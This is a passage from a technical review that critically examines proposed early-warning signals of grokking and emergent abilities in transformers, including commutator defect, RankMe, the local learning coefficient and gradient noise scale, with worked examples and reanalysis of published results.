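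Acting on these alarms has not brought clear benefits either. In Golwala's experiments, temporarily raising the learning rate or weight decay after an ILDR alarm brought grokking forward by about 600 steps, and cutting weight decay delayed it by more than 10,000. Golwala takes this as evidence that ILDR tracks a condition for generalization, but did not try the same changes at other times, when they might have worked just as well. Wang and colleagues did compare timings, halving the learning rate at a fixed step, at a random step, or when the residual triggered an alarm. Using the alarm gave no reliable speed-up over the other two schedules, and one in ten of the runs that used it failed to grok.

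## Order-dependence of gradient steps as a warning of grokking

Another possible warning of grokking is a rise in the commutator defect, the normalized distance between the weights after two gradient steps taken in one order and in the reverse order. The order matters only where the loss curves, because there the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, found that the defect rises before small transformers grok modular arithmetic.

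### Two batches, two orders

To measure the defect, Xu starts from the current weights $\theta$ and draws two random batches, A and B. Stepping on A and then on B gives

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta - \eta\, g_A(\theta) - \eta\, g_B\big(\theta - \eta\, g_A(\theta)\big),$$

and swapping the batches gives $\theta_{BA}$. The defect is

$$D = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert \eta g_B\rVert}.$$

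An example with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows why $D$ measures curvature. Both weights start at 0, the loss on batch A is $x$, the loss on batch B is $y + 3xy$, and $\eta = 0.1$. The gradient of A is $(1, 0)$ everywhere, while the gradient of B is $(3y,\ 1+3x)$.

| Order | Weights after the first step | Gradient at the second step | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | $(-0.1,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 0.7)$ | $(-0.1,\ -0.07)$ |
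| B, then A | $(0,\ -0.1)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(-0.1,\ -0.1)$ |

The endpoints are 0.03 apart. Dividing by $0.1 \times 0.1$ gives 3, the coefficient of $xy$ and the only nonzero value in B's Hessian, where it appears twice by symmetry. The calculation therefore recovers a second derivative using only gradients. Without the $xy$ term, both orders would end at $(-0.1, -0.1)$ and the defect would be zero.

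The same reasoning works for any smooth loss. After a step on A, the gradient of B has changed by about $-\eta H_B g_A$, where $H_B$ is B's Hessian. Subtracting the two orders leaves

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

Mathematicians call the expression in brackets a Lie bracket.

The normalization can make the defect rise even when curvature doesn't change. If both gradients shrink to a twentieth of their length, the distance between the end points falls by a factor of 20, but the denominator falls by a factor of 400. The defect therefore rises twentyfold, from 3 to 60 in the example. Gradients shrink as a network memorizes its training data, though curvature often shrinks too as the network becomes confident. Recording the distance and the gradient lengths separately would show which of them drives a rise.

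The trial steps also differ from the training steps, because Xu trains with AdamW but measures the defect with plain gradient steps of size 0.001. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) shows that the effect of order is proportional to $\eta^2$ without optimizer memory but can be proportional to $\eta$ with it. The defect is therefore a probe of the loss around the current weights, not a measure of how much batch order affects the actual run.

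### Alarms on three kinds of task

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extended the method from modular arithmetic to two other tasks. In SCAN, a transformer with about 1.5 million parameters learns from 2,048 examples to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a transformer with about 150,000 parameters learns from 50 strings of parentheses to report how deeply nested each position is.

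The alarm goes off at the first measurement where the defect is above 20 and also more than ten times its baseline, the median of the first three measurements. Each measurement is the median over five pairs of batches and takes 20 gradient computations, so measuring every 100 steps adds roughly 20% to training compute if the batches are of normal size.

| Task | Runs that grokked | Grokking runs with an earlier alarm | Lead time (steps) | Fitted exponent |
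|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 12 of 13 | 11 | 800 to 112,000 | 1.18 |
| Dyck | 15 of 16 | 15 | 200 to 65,000 | 1.13 |

The SCAN run without an alarm grokked at step 2,500. For Dyck, Xu's summary gives 14 runs with an alarm before grokking, but the run-by-run results list 15, and reproducing the published exponent requires all 15. Both results tables omit the run that never grokked, so they don't show whether it set off an alarm.

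In the earlier experiments, a transformer with about 290,000 parameters was trained on six operations modulo 97 and grokked four of them. In all 12 grokking runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%. Xu reports a sign test with $p \approx 0.0002$, which shows that the alarm came first more consistently than chance would explain, but an alarm set for step 1,000 in every run would have passed the same test.

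Xu then varied the learning rate and found the exponent of 1.27 from 43 runs. The four operations grokked at all six learning rates. With three seeds for each combination, up to 72 runs grokked, so as many as 29 may have had no detectable alarm. At the two highest learning rates, networks grokked in under 1,000 steps, and the defect rose at the same time as accuracy.

The long lead times also depend on how Xu dates grokking. The SCAN and Dyck results use the first step at which test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu uses the first time accuracy reaches 95%. With the same alarms, that definition cuts the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 on three Dyck runs, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on three SCAN runs.

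The problem is especially clear in one Dyck run, where the alarm came at step 900 and the official grokking date is step 11,900, a lead of 11,000 steps. But test accuracy also first passed 98% at step 900, then swung above and below that level for thousands of steps. So the alarm preceded the point at which accuracy settled, but not the first time it passed 98%.

### The power law

Xu fits the lead time $\Delta t$ on each task to a power of the grokking time,

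$$\Delta t = C\, t_{\mathrm{grok}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

All three exponents are above 1, so the lead makes up a larger share of training when grokking takes longer. Xu suggests that this is a universal property of grokking. But the lead is the grokking time minus the alarm time, so any alarm that always comes early will produce an exponent above 1.

Suppose the alarm always goes off at step 1,000. A network that groks at step 2,000 then has a lead of 1,000, and one that groks at step 100,000 has a lead of 99,000. The exponent that connects these two points is

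$$\frac{\log(99{,}000/1{,}000)}{\log(100{,}000/2{,}000)} \approx 1.17.$$

More generally, if an alarm fires at a fixed step $s$, the slope on a log-log plot is $t_{\mathrm{grok}}/(t_{\mathrm{grok}} - s)$, which is above 1.

The SCAN alarms come close to this case, falling between steps 700 and 3,000 while grokking times range from 1,700 to 115,000 steps. Setting all 11 alarms to step 1,000 and refitting gives an exponent of 1.21, slightly higher than the 1.18 from the real alarms. The modular arithmetic alarms vary more, from around step 1,600 at a learning rate of 0.001 to around step 8,000 at the lowest learning rate. Grokking time increases about fiftyfold over the same range, so the exponent is again above 1.

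A power law with an exponent above 1 can't hold indefinitely either, because the predicted lead would eventually exceed the time to grokking itself. For SCAN, the formula $\Delta t = 0.149\, t_{\mathrm{grok}}^{1.18}$ gives a lead longer than $t_{\mathrm{grok}}$ once grokking takes more than about 39,000 steps. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

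The Dyck exponent of 1.13 is also fragile. Its standard error is 0.10, so it is not clearly above 1. Xu reports that an earlier fit with only three learning rates gave 0.91. Leaving out the single run with a 200-step lead lowers the exponent to about 0.97.

The run-by-run results show how hard it is to predict from the alarm when grokking will come. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both set off the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Three Dyck runs with the same learning rate all set off the alarm at step 200 and grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu proposes that generalization is likely to follow an alarm within a predictable window, but that window would have to be very wide, even for runs with the same settings.

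### Whether the alarm stays silent without grokking

The two modular operations that never grokked, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, serve as controls for false alarms. Their defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline, well above the tenfold growth that the alarm requires. The alarm also requires the defect to pass 20, which would have happened in the control with the most growth, 47-fold, if its baseline was above about 0.43. Xu describes the onset of defect growth as necessary but not sufficient for grokking, which implies that controls did set off the alarm, though there is no count of how many.

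The defect grew much more in the runs that grokked, by a factor of at least 513. A higher threshold would separate the two groups, but only later in training, since Xu found that their curves overlap early. It would also fail on another set of controls. When Xu trained networks on the four grokking operations without weight decay, the defect grew at a comparable rate, but the networks did not generalize. Xu concludes that the defect can show that the loss landscape is changing, but not whether grokking will follow.

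The SCAN and Dyck experiments don't fill this gap. Xu reports no false positives among six controls without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls grokked. The false alarm rate depends on how many of the six set off the alarm.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, tested networks that learn several operations at once and reports that the alarm preceded grokking in all 42 conditions. These represent only 24 separate runs, because 27 of the conditions came from nine networks that each learned three operations and had one alarm for all three. The lead also varied greatly with weight decay. In networks learning two operations, it averaged 68,000 of 98,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1, but only 800 of 16,200 at 0.5.

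At low weight decay, part of that long lead may come from the alarm rule. The defect repeatedly jumped to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and then fell back, and any such jump can trigger an alarm that fires the first time the defect crosses a threshold. A rolling median of the defect stayed flat until just before grokking. A rule that ignored brief jumps would probably give fewer false alarms, but also much less warning. Large negative Hessian eigenvalues could also give false alarms, since they appeared even without weight decay, when no grokking followed.

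### Suppressing and amplifying the effect

Xu also tested whether the changes in curvature cause grokking. Xu first found the few directions along which the weights moved most in an ordinary run, then started new runs in which the part of the gradient outside those directions was removed or penalized. In other runs, Xu tried to increase the defect with kicks along the direction that separates $\theta_{AB}$ from $\theta_{BA}$ or with repeated noise.

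| Change to training | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grokked at about 3,200 | Grokked at 9,500 to 17,500 | Grokked at about 2,900 |
| Kicks | No effect | Did not grok | Grokked at about 1,500 |
| Noise | No effect | Grokked at about 8,500 | Grokked about 40% sooner |
| Outside gradient removed | Did not grok | Grokked at about 28,500 | Grokked at about 4,500 |
| Outside gradient penalized | Did not grok | Did not grok | Delayed |

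Suppression delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, which Xu takes as evidence that the curvature is necessary. But suppression also restricts where the weights can move. On modular arithmetic, complete suppression left the optimizer only 16 of about 290,000 directions to move in, and confining it to 16 random directions also prevented grokking.

Partial removal looks more specific. Removing 75% of the gradient outside the main directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, whereas doing the same with 16 random directions changed the timing by less than 50. But the random directions are a weak control because they contain almost none of the gradient, so the treatment multiplies nearly the whole gradient by 0.25. Adam divides out changes in overall scale, so its steps barely change. Using the main directions changes the balance between different parts of the gradient, which Adam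 doesn't cancel.

Stronger suppression doesn't seem to make grokking consistently less likely either. In a network learning addition and multiplication together, Xu found that removing between 10% and 25% of the outside gradient prevented grokking within 50,000 steps, but removing 50% only delayed it to about step 37,000. Xu suggests that the larger change opens another route to the general solution. This result comes from one seed.

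Amplification gave mixed results. The clearest success was the kick on Dyck, which roughly halved the time to grok from the same starting weights. The gain on SCAN is less certain. The amplified run grokked at 8,500 steps, 11% sooner than the fastest unmodified run at 9,500. Xu reports a speed-up of about 32% over that run, but 32% would fit a comparison with a run that grokked at about 12,500.

Noise could also speed up grokking by lowering curvature. In *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues added random noise to a transformer's weights to regularize the Hessian and smooth out an unstable training loss. Combined with high weight decay, this made grokking at least 50% faster than existing methods on seven arithmetic tasks. Faster grokking after adding noise is therefore weak evidence that greater curvature caused it.

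### Order effects in larger transformers

In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) tested the mathematics behind the defect on much larger models. They fine-tuned small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, in nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters, using a mixture of five language tasks. They then compared a step on one task followed by a step on another with the same steps in reverse order. Unlike Xu, they divided the distance between the end points by the length of the combined step, so shrinking all the gradients equally leaves their measure unchanged.

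On the seven models whose Hessian calculations passed a numerical check, the Lie bracket predicted the measured difference almost perfectly, with a median ratio of measured to predicted values of 1.002 when both calculations used the same batches. This confirms that the second-order approximation is accurate at realistic step sizes. The learning rate at which order began to matter varied by a factor of about 1,000 across models and pairs of tasks, so a fixed threshold would not transfer well between models. The pretrained models also showed order effects before this fine-tuning.

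Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko had also preregistered a harder test on four new models. They estimated the bracket from one sample of data, took the two steps in both orders on a second sample, and measured the effect on the loss with a third. The predicted and actual differences between end points had a median cosine similarity of 0.043, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the forecast failed the test, which required more than 0.5. The predicted effects on the loss were far worse than a forecast of no effect, with an $R^2$ of −560.

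Those figures cover only 47 of the 120 combinations of model, seed and task pair. The other 73 needed a step size outside the allowed range, which made the overall test invalid under its own rules. The direction of the order effect still seems to depend heavily on which examples are in the batches, since the cosine similarity was 0.9987 when the bracket and the steps used the same sample.

This result doesn't refute Xu's alarm, which uses only the length of the difference and takes a median over several pairs of batches. Length appears to be more stable than direction. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used noisy single-batch estimates, the median onset for each model was still within a factor of 1.7 of the prediction. But if the direction changes with the sample, an observer can't use it to tell which weights or abilities are about to change.

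Other researchers have studied order effects without testing whether they warn of grokking. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses the same bracket to choose the order of datasets when fine-tuning a model on several of them. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973 and changed only the order of the examples. Two fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy within 700 epochs, while ordinary shuffling reached 0.3% after 5,000 epochs. A fourth order suppressed learning entirely. In all four cases, the part of the gradient that depended on order made up about 85% of the gradient's length.

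LeDoux's measure differs from Xu's, but the result shows that large order effects can occur with or without generalization. LeDoux attributes the difference in outcomes to whether the effects of successive steps point in a consistent direction, which can't be determined from the length of a single commutator. Xu's three papers appear to be the only tests of order-dependence as a warning of grokking, and all use small transformers on synthetic tasks.

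## Curvature, gradient and representation measures compared on the same models

The grokking studies used different networks, tasks and rules for dating events, so their lead times can't be ranked. Billa tracked five measures on the same checkpoints, using six small transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters and three models from Pythia, a family of language models released with many checkpoints for studying training. RankMe clearly did best. It measures the effective number of dimensions used by a set of hidden states, the vectors that a transformer passes between its layers. But it is a poor predictor of what a network will learn, because it moves at about the same time whatever the network goes on to learn.

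### Five measures and how to date them

Each small transformer learned eight tasks together: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, parity, addition, remainders, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty; for example, multiplication ranged from one-digit to two-digit numbers. Every batch mixed freshly generated examples from all 24 combinations of task and difficulty. The models had no fixed training set to memorize, so Billa was studying the sudden appearance of abilities rather than grokking.

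To compute RankMe for a task, Billa ran 200 examples through the network and collected the final layer's hidden states in a matrix. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of that matrix give its extent along each independent direction. RankMe turns them into shares and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

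Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one of them is ten times as large as the other three, RankMe drops to about 2.2.

Two of the other measures apply the same idea to gradients. The gradient effective rank uses the gradients of 200 individual examples, and it falls when those gradients point in fewer independent directions. The gradient covariance rank uses the covariance of gradients across a batch. To save computation, Billa calculated it from only the first 50,000 weights, which are mostly in the embeddings and early layers. Those weights make up 12% of the smallest network but 0.06% of one with 85 million parameters. The remaining measures are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the local learning coefficient (LLC), an estimate of the model's effective complexity.

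Billa has used more than one rule for dating a transition. An earlier version of the paper, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, correlated checkpoint-to-checkpoint changes in each measure with changes in performance, shifting one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints. A measure counted as a precursor if the best match put it ahead of performance with a correlation stronger than 0.3. A noisy measure can meet this standard by chance, since 20 of the 41 possible shifts put the measure ahead. The rule also can't detect a lead of more than 20 checkpoints, which is 2,000 steps when checkpoints are 100 steps apart, as they are in the first 10,000 steps.

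The later comparison tests whether each curve shows a discrete event before the network acquires the task, defined as reaching 50% accuracy and staying there. For RankMe, the event is the lowest point of the curve. The results for eight hard cases on the smallest network were as follows.

| Measure | Event before acquisition | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 8 of 8 | Swings between 200 and 1,600 within 2,000 steps |
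| Gradient covariance rank | 8 of 8 | Noisy |
| Gradient effective rank | 3 of 8 | No consistent early change |
| LLC | None | No discrete event to date |
| RankMe | 8 of 8 | A clean fall and recovery |

The Hessian eigenvalue's perfect score is weak evidence that it gives early warning. A curve that swings eightfold within 2,000 steps will show an apparent event before almost any task that takes several thousand steps to learn, and would probably show one even if the network learned nothing. The gradient covariance rank has a similar problem, and under the earlier rule it came first in only about half of cases, roughly what chance could produce.

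### Why easy tasks gave no warning

In the first few hundred steps, RankMe fell sharply on every task, in every layer and at every model size. The networks learned the easy tasks during this collapse. In the earlier version's results, every model could copy three tokens by step 200, so at most two checkpoints after the start of training could show a signal. Because the drop happens on all tasks at once, it also can't show which task the network is about to learn.

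Whether a task is easy depends on the network. The smallest model needed 19,000 steps to learn the parity of eight bits, while all the larger ones needed 800 or fewer. In the earlier version, RankMe came first in 86% of all cases for the smallest model but only 25% for a 25-million-parameter model, mainly because the larger model learned the easy tasks during the collapse. An alarm that works on a small model could therefore give no warning for the same ability in a large one.

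On Pythia, Billa measured curvature for the whole model, using random text, and found no useful warning. The loss on mixed text is a weighted sum of losses on many kinds of text, so its Hessian is a weighted sum too:

$$H = \sum_i w_i H_i.$$

Suppose one ability affects 0.1% of the loss, and the sharpness of its part of the loss doubles from 100 to 200. Its contribution to $H$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the largest eigenvalue of the rest of $H$ is 50 and fluctuates by a few percent, the fluctuations will hide this increase. Under the earlier rule, whole-model curvature came before improvements in only 17% of comparisons.

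Measuring curvature separately for each ability would avoid this dilution, but it requires a set of examples for each one. As with Golwala's ILDR alarm, an observer with such examples could instead test the ability directly.

### What RankMe's lead is worth

RankMe reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps on every task, so the minimum comes before anything the network learns later. The same would be true of a commutator-defect alarm that always went off at step 1,000. The smallest network learned the middle level of remainders at step 6,500, which gave RankMe a lead of at least 5,500 steps, but the step count alone would have given as good a warning. Using log-probability instead of accuracy to determine when the network learned this task could remove most or all of that lead.

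The learning rate may also influence when RankMe reaches its minimum. In all the models whose settings Billa lists, the learning rate rose from zero over the first 1,000 steps, the same period in which RankMe fell and began to recover. Training the same network with a longer warmup would show whether the minimum then comes later.

Billa reports that the RankMe signal came before acquisition in every hard case at the middle level of difficulty, across model sizes. In a broader count, it came first in 89% of cases at two sizes. Neither figure is much use for estimating false alarms, because nearly every network eventually learned nearly every task. The earlier version reports one exception, in which the smallest network's representations collapsed on the hardest multiplication task but it never reached 50% accuracy. By the accuracy rule, this was a false alarm.

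RankMe would be more useful if its value predicted what the network would learn. It fell to about 2 on remainders at every model size, while its average minimum on multiplication was about 5. Billa conjectures that the minimum is the smallest number of dimensions the task requires, since remainders can be arranged on a two-dimensional circle. This is hard to reconcile with the smallest network reaching its minimum thousands of steps before it could compute mid-level remainders. The circuit that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition also uses five frequencies, which take ten dimensions. A simpler explanation is that a network early in training gives almost the same answer whatever the input, so its hidden states barely differ. If they were all identical, RankMe would be exactly 1.

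The minimum did not predict the order in which the networks learned the hard tasks. In the earlier version, its correlation with the order across all tasks was between 0.57 and 0.90, but most of that came from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which can be done from the task descriptions alone. A stricter test used pairs of tasks that models of different sizes learned in opposite orders. RankMe predicted the direction of the change in only 26% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

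The speed of recovery after the minimum did not predict the order in which networks learned the tasks either. Networks recovered further before learning the later tasks, but they also had more time to do so.

### The 49,000-step lead in Pythia

The most striking lead was in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, where RankMe's transition came about 49,000 steps before performance improved on one benchmark. Billa takes this as a sign that the pattern seen in small networks can persist in larger models when a task is hard enough.

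The lead has the same weakness as those in the small networks. In Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, RankMe reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256 on all seven benchmarks. If the largest model behaves similarly, the lead mostly measures how late that model learned the task. The result also comes from only one task in one training run.

The earlier version examined the same model more closely between steps 50,000 and 80,000, which include a sudden improvement in arithmetic at about step 65,000. RankMe declined steadily on all seven benchmarks, with nothing distinctive near the improvement. In the 160-million-parameter model, RankMe tended to change after performance did, and in the 410-million-parameter model the results were mixed. Billa suggests that the signal appears only when the test examples match the training data, as they did in the eight small tasks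 but not in benchmarks applied to a model trained on general text. The benchmarks also had only 16 to 200 examples each, so noise could have hidden a real signal. But if the signal does require matching examples, it can't be used to watch for abilities that nobody has anticipated.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

The LLC also produced no early event, but the theory behind it gives it a stronger claim to detect reorganization than any of the other measures. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many different weights give the same output. The LLC measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly" becomes stricter. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

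$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the LLC.

With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, cutting $\epsilon$ by a factor of 10,000 cuts the width of the region by a factor of 100, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. With a loss of $w^4$, the width falls only by a factor of 10, so $\lambda = \tfrac14$. If the loss doesn't depend on the weight at all, the width stays the same and $\lambda = 0$. The second derivative at the minimum is zero in both of the last two cases, so the Hessian can't be used to distinguish them. A network with $d$ weights that all behave like the first case has an LLC of $d/2$, and redundancy lowers this value.

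Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint $w^*$, they take gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty of strength $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is proportional to how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampler is biased toward low loss. In a redundant network, the sampler can change the weights without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

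One weight with loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$ shows how the settings matter. The sampler settles into a bell curve with variance $1/(n\beta a+\gamma)$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

Without the pull, this is exactly $\tfrac12$, the correct value, for any curvature $a$. With $n\beta = 30$ and $a = 1$, it is 0.43 when $\gamma = 5$ and only 0.0015 when $\gamma = 10{,}000$. With a strong pull, therefore, all but the steepest directions contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Billa used $\gamma = 10{,}000$, though with a different temperature setting. Repeated estimates at three checkpoints agreed to within about 5%, which shows that the estimate is repeatable but not that another setting would give a curve of the same shape.

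### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the LLC to divide training into stages. Their reasoning starts from an idealized learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it fits the data. Such a learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

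$$F = nL + \lambda\log n.$$

For example, one solution might have a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 10, and another a loss of 0.29 and an LLC of 20. With fewer than about 9,100 examples, the learner selects the first, simpler solution. Above that number, it switches abruptly to the second, because its lower loss outweighs its higher LLC.

Predicting a switch with this formula would require knowing the loss and LLC of a solution that the network hasn't found yet. The switch it describes also happens as the number of examples grows, while ordinary training updates the weights step by step. Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as motivation and acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training is not yet understood.

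They estimated the LLC of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters throughout training, and placed stage boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off. Then they searched for changes within each stage.

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
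| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The match between the stages and the induction circuit is good evidence that the LLC responds to real reorganizations, but it responds while they are happening. Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and looking for points where its slope was close to zero, so recognizing a boundary depends partly on the values that come after it.

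An earlier sign of the induction circuit appeared during the second stage, when the attention heads that would later form it began to read from and write to the same directions. This happened before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. But the sign came from a separate measurement of how the heads interact, and Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads mattered only because they had seen the finished circuit.

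They repeated the exercise with a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. The LLC again divided training into five stages, and they found no significant change in the last. In each model, one of the four boundaries therefore led into a stage with no known reorganization. These two boundaries could be false alarms, or the measurements could have missed a reorganization. Hessian statistics did not reveal the boundaries in this second model.

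Hoogland and colleagues say only that the stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, but the earlier version of Billa's paper describes them as finding that the LLC moves before behaviour. It contrasts this with its own result, in which the LLC and behaviour moved together in 23 of 24 cases. The two studies therefore agree more than Billa suggests.

### The LLC during grokking

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, used the LLC to study delayed generalization. They trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53 and similar tasks. The LLC curve closely followed the validation loss, even though they computed the LLC from training data alone. In a later version, they confirmed this over 100 random seeds and found that the LLC peaked before the network generalized and then fell.

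Billa cites the work of Cullen and colleagues as evidence that the LLC tracks grokking rather than predicting it. Cullen and colleagues did not test a forecast, so the LLC peak could still be useful. However, an observer would recognize the peak only once the LLC had started to fall, and Cullen and colleagues report that this fall coincides with the fall in validation loss. A live alarm based on the peak would therefore probably leave little time to act.

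The LLC needs only training data, which is an advantage when no held-out data are available. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, also needs only training data and also peaked before generalization, so this simpler measure may work as well as the LLC in this setting. The LLC took roughly 2,100 sampling steps at each of about 1,000 checkpoints, more than twice the number of steps in training.

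Cullen and colleagues explain the fall in LLC as a move from a complicated memorizing solution to a simpler general one. The evidence for the fall comes from the experiments, and the formulas don't establish this explanation on their own. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, all active, the formula for the general solution gives an LLC of about 81,000, while the formula for memorization gives at most about 27,000. These figures aren't directly comparable because the memorization formula treats the first layer as frozen, which removes most of the weights from the count.

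They also found that higher learning rates led to a lower LLC peak and less severe grokking, measured as the average gap between training and validation accuracy. The height of the peak might therefore help forecast the length of the delay. But the learning rate could explain both trends, as it might explain the early oscillations that Notsawo and colleagues studied.

### The case for tracking stages without a forecast

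Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how a network's internal mechanisms form during training, can reasonably reply to these objections that the LLC doesn't have to forecast a change to be useful. Hoogland and colleagues describe it as an "unsupervised" alternative to circuit-specific measures like those of Nanda and colleagues, because it can detect a change without anyone knowing in advance what to look for.

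Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, their regression model kept improving on typical inputs, so the loss showed no sign of a problem. Over the same period, the LLC fell sharply, the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. Someone tracking the LLC would have had a reason to inspect those checkpoints and might have found the new weakness before deploying the model.

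Detecting a change while it is happening can also leave time to intervene. The induction circuit took about 10,000 steps to form, from the start of the third stage to the end of the fourth. A signal halfway through such a change would still allow some of the early intervention that Kendiukhov calls for. Developers could save more checkpoints, run more tests or pause the run while they investigate.

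Hoogland and colleagues, however, expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to appear as separate stages in the LLC of a whole model. A narrow but dangerous ability could go unnoticed, for the same reason that whole-model curvature missed individual abilities in Pythia. Even when the LLC does move, someone still has to work out what changed in the model, and the final stages of both models remain unexplained. Later work estimates the LLC separately for parts of a network and for particular kinds of data. That could reveal smaller changes, but developers would again have to decide in advance which parts and data to watch.

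## Gradient noise scale and the formation of induction heads

Estimating the LLC takes a separate sampling run at every checkpoint. The gradient noise scale takes almost no extra compute, and some developers already record it. It measures how much the gradients of individual examples vary relative to the size of their average. Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) mention in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* that OpenAI used it to guide the batch size for GPT-3.

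The formation of induction heads is a good test case for whether optimizer state gives early warning of internal reorganization. Induction heads form in nearly every language model with two or more layers, and researchers can already predict the timing from the training settings alone. No published study appears to have tracked the gradient noise scale, the gradient norm or Adam's second moment as the heads form.

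### Estimating the noise scale from two batch sizes

Let $G$ be the gradient averaged over all the training data, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, adds up the variances of all the gradient's components. The noise scale is

$$\mathcal B = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides the noise variance by $B$, so the squared length of a batch gradient is on average

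$$\mathbb E\,|G_B|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

One batch size gives one equation with two unknowns, and a second batch size supplies the other equation. Suppose the mean squared length is 0.05 for batches of 1,000 and 0.014 for batches of 10,000. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) = \frac{0.05-0.014}{1/1{,}000-1/10{,}000} = 40, \qquad |G|^2 = 0.05-\frac{40}{1{,}000} = 0.01,$$

and the noise scale is 4,000. At that batch size, the signal and the noise in a batch gradient are equally large. Large training runs produce both measurements anyway, because each machine computes a gradient on its own share of the batch before the machines average them.

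If $|G|^2$ now falls to 0.005 while $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ stays at 40, the noise scale doubles to 8,000. This happens only because the loss has become flatter; the per-example gradients vary exactly as much as before. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $|G|^2$, so the slope of the loss curve already gives a rough estimate of the denominator. A monitor should therefore record $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ and $|G|^2$ separately.

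*Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured gradient variance in language models and found that it grows as the weights move away from their starting values. A rise in the numerator, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is therefore normal, and only a departure from this trend could be a warning.

### A number for choosing batch sizes

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, introduced the noise scale to answer a practical question, namely how large a batch can get before the extra examples stop paying for themselves. They started from the expected change in loss after a step of size $\eta$ along a batch gradient,

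$$-\eta|G|^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2\Big(G^\top HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\Big).$$

With the best possible step size, the improvement is a fraction $1/(1+\mathcal B_{\mathrm{full}}/B)$ of what the exact gradient would achieve, where

$$\mathcal B_{\mathrm{full}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^\top HG}.$$

If the loss has the same curvature in every direction, the Hessian $H$ cancels and leaves the simpler ratio $\mathcal B$. McCandlish and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, but they mostly use $\mathcal B$ because it takes much less computation.

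Over a whole run, the same reasoning gives the number of steps $S$ needed to reach a given loss,

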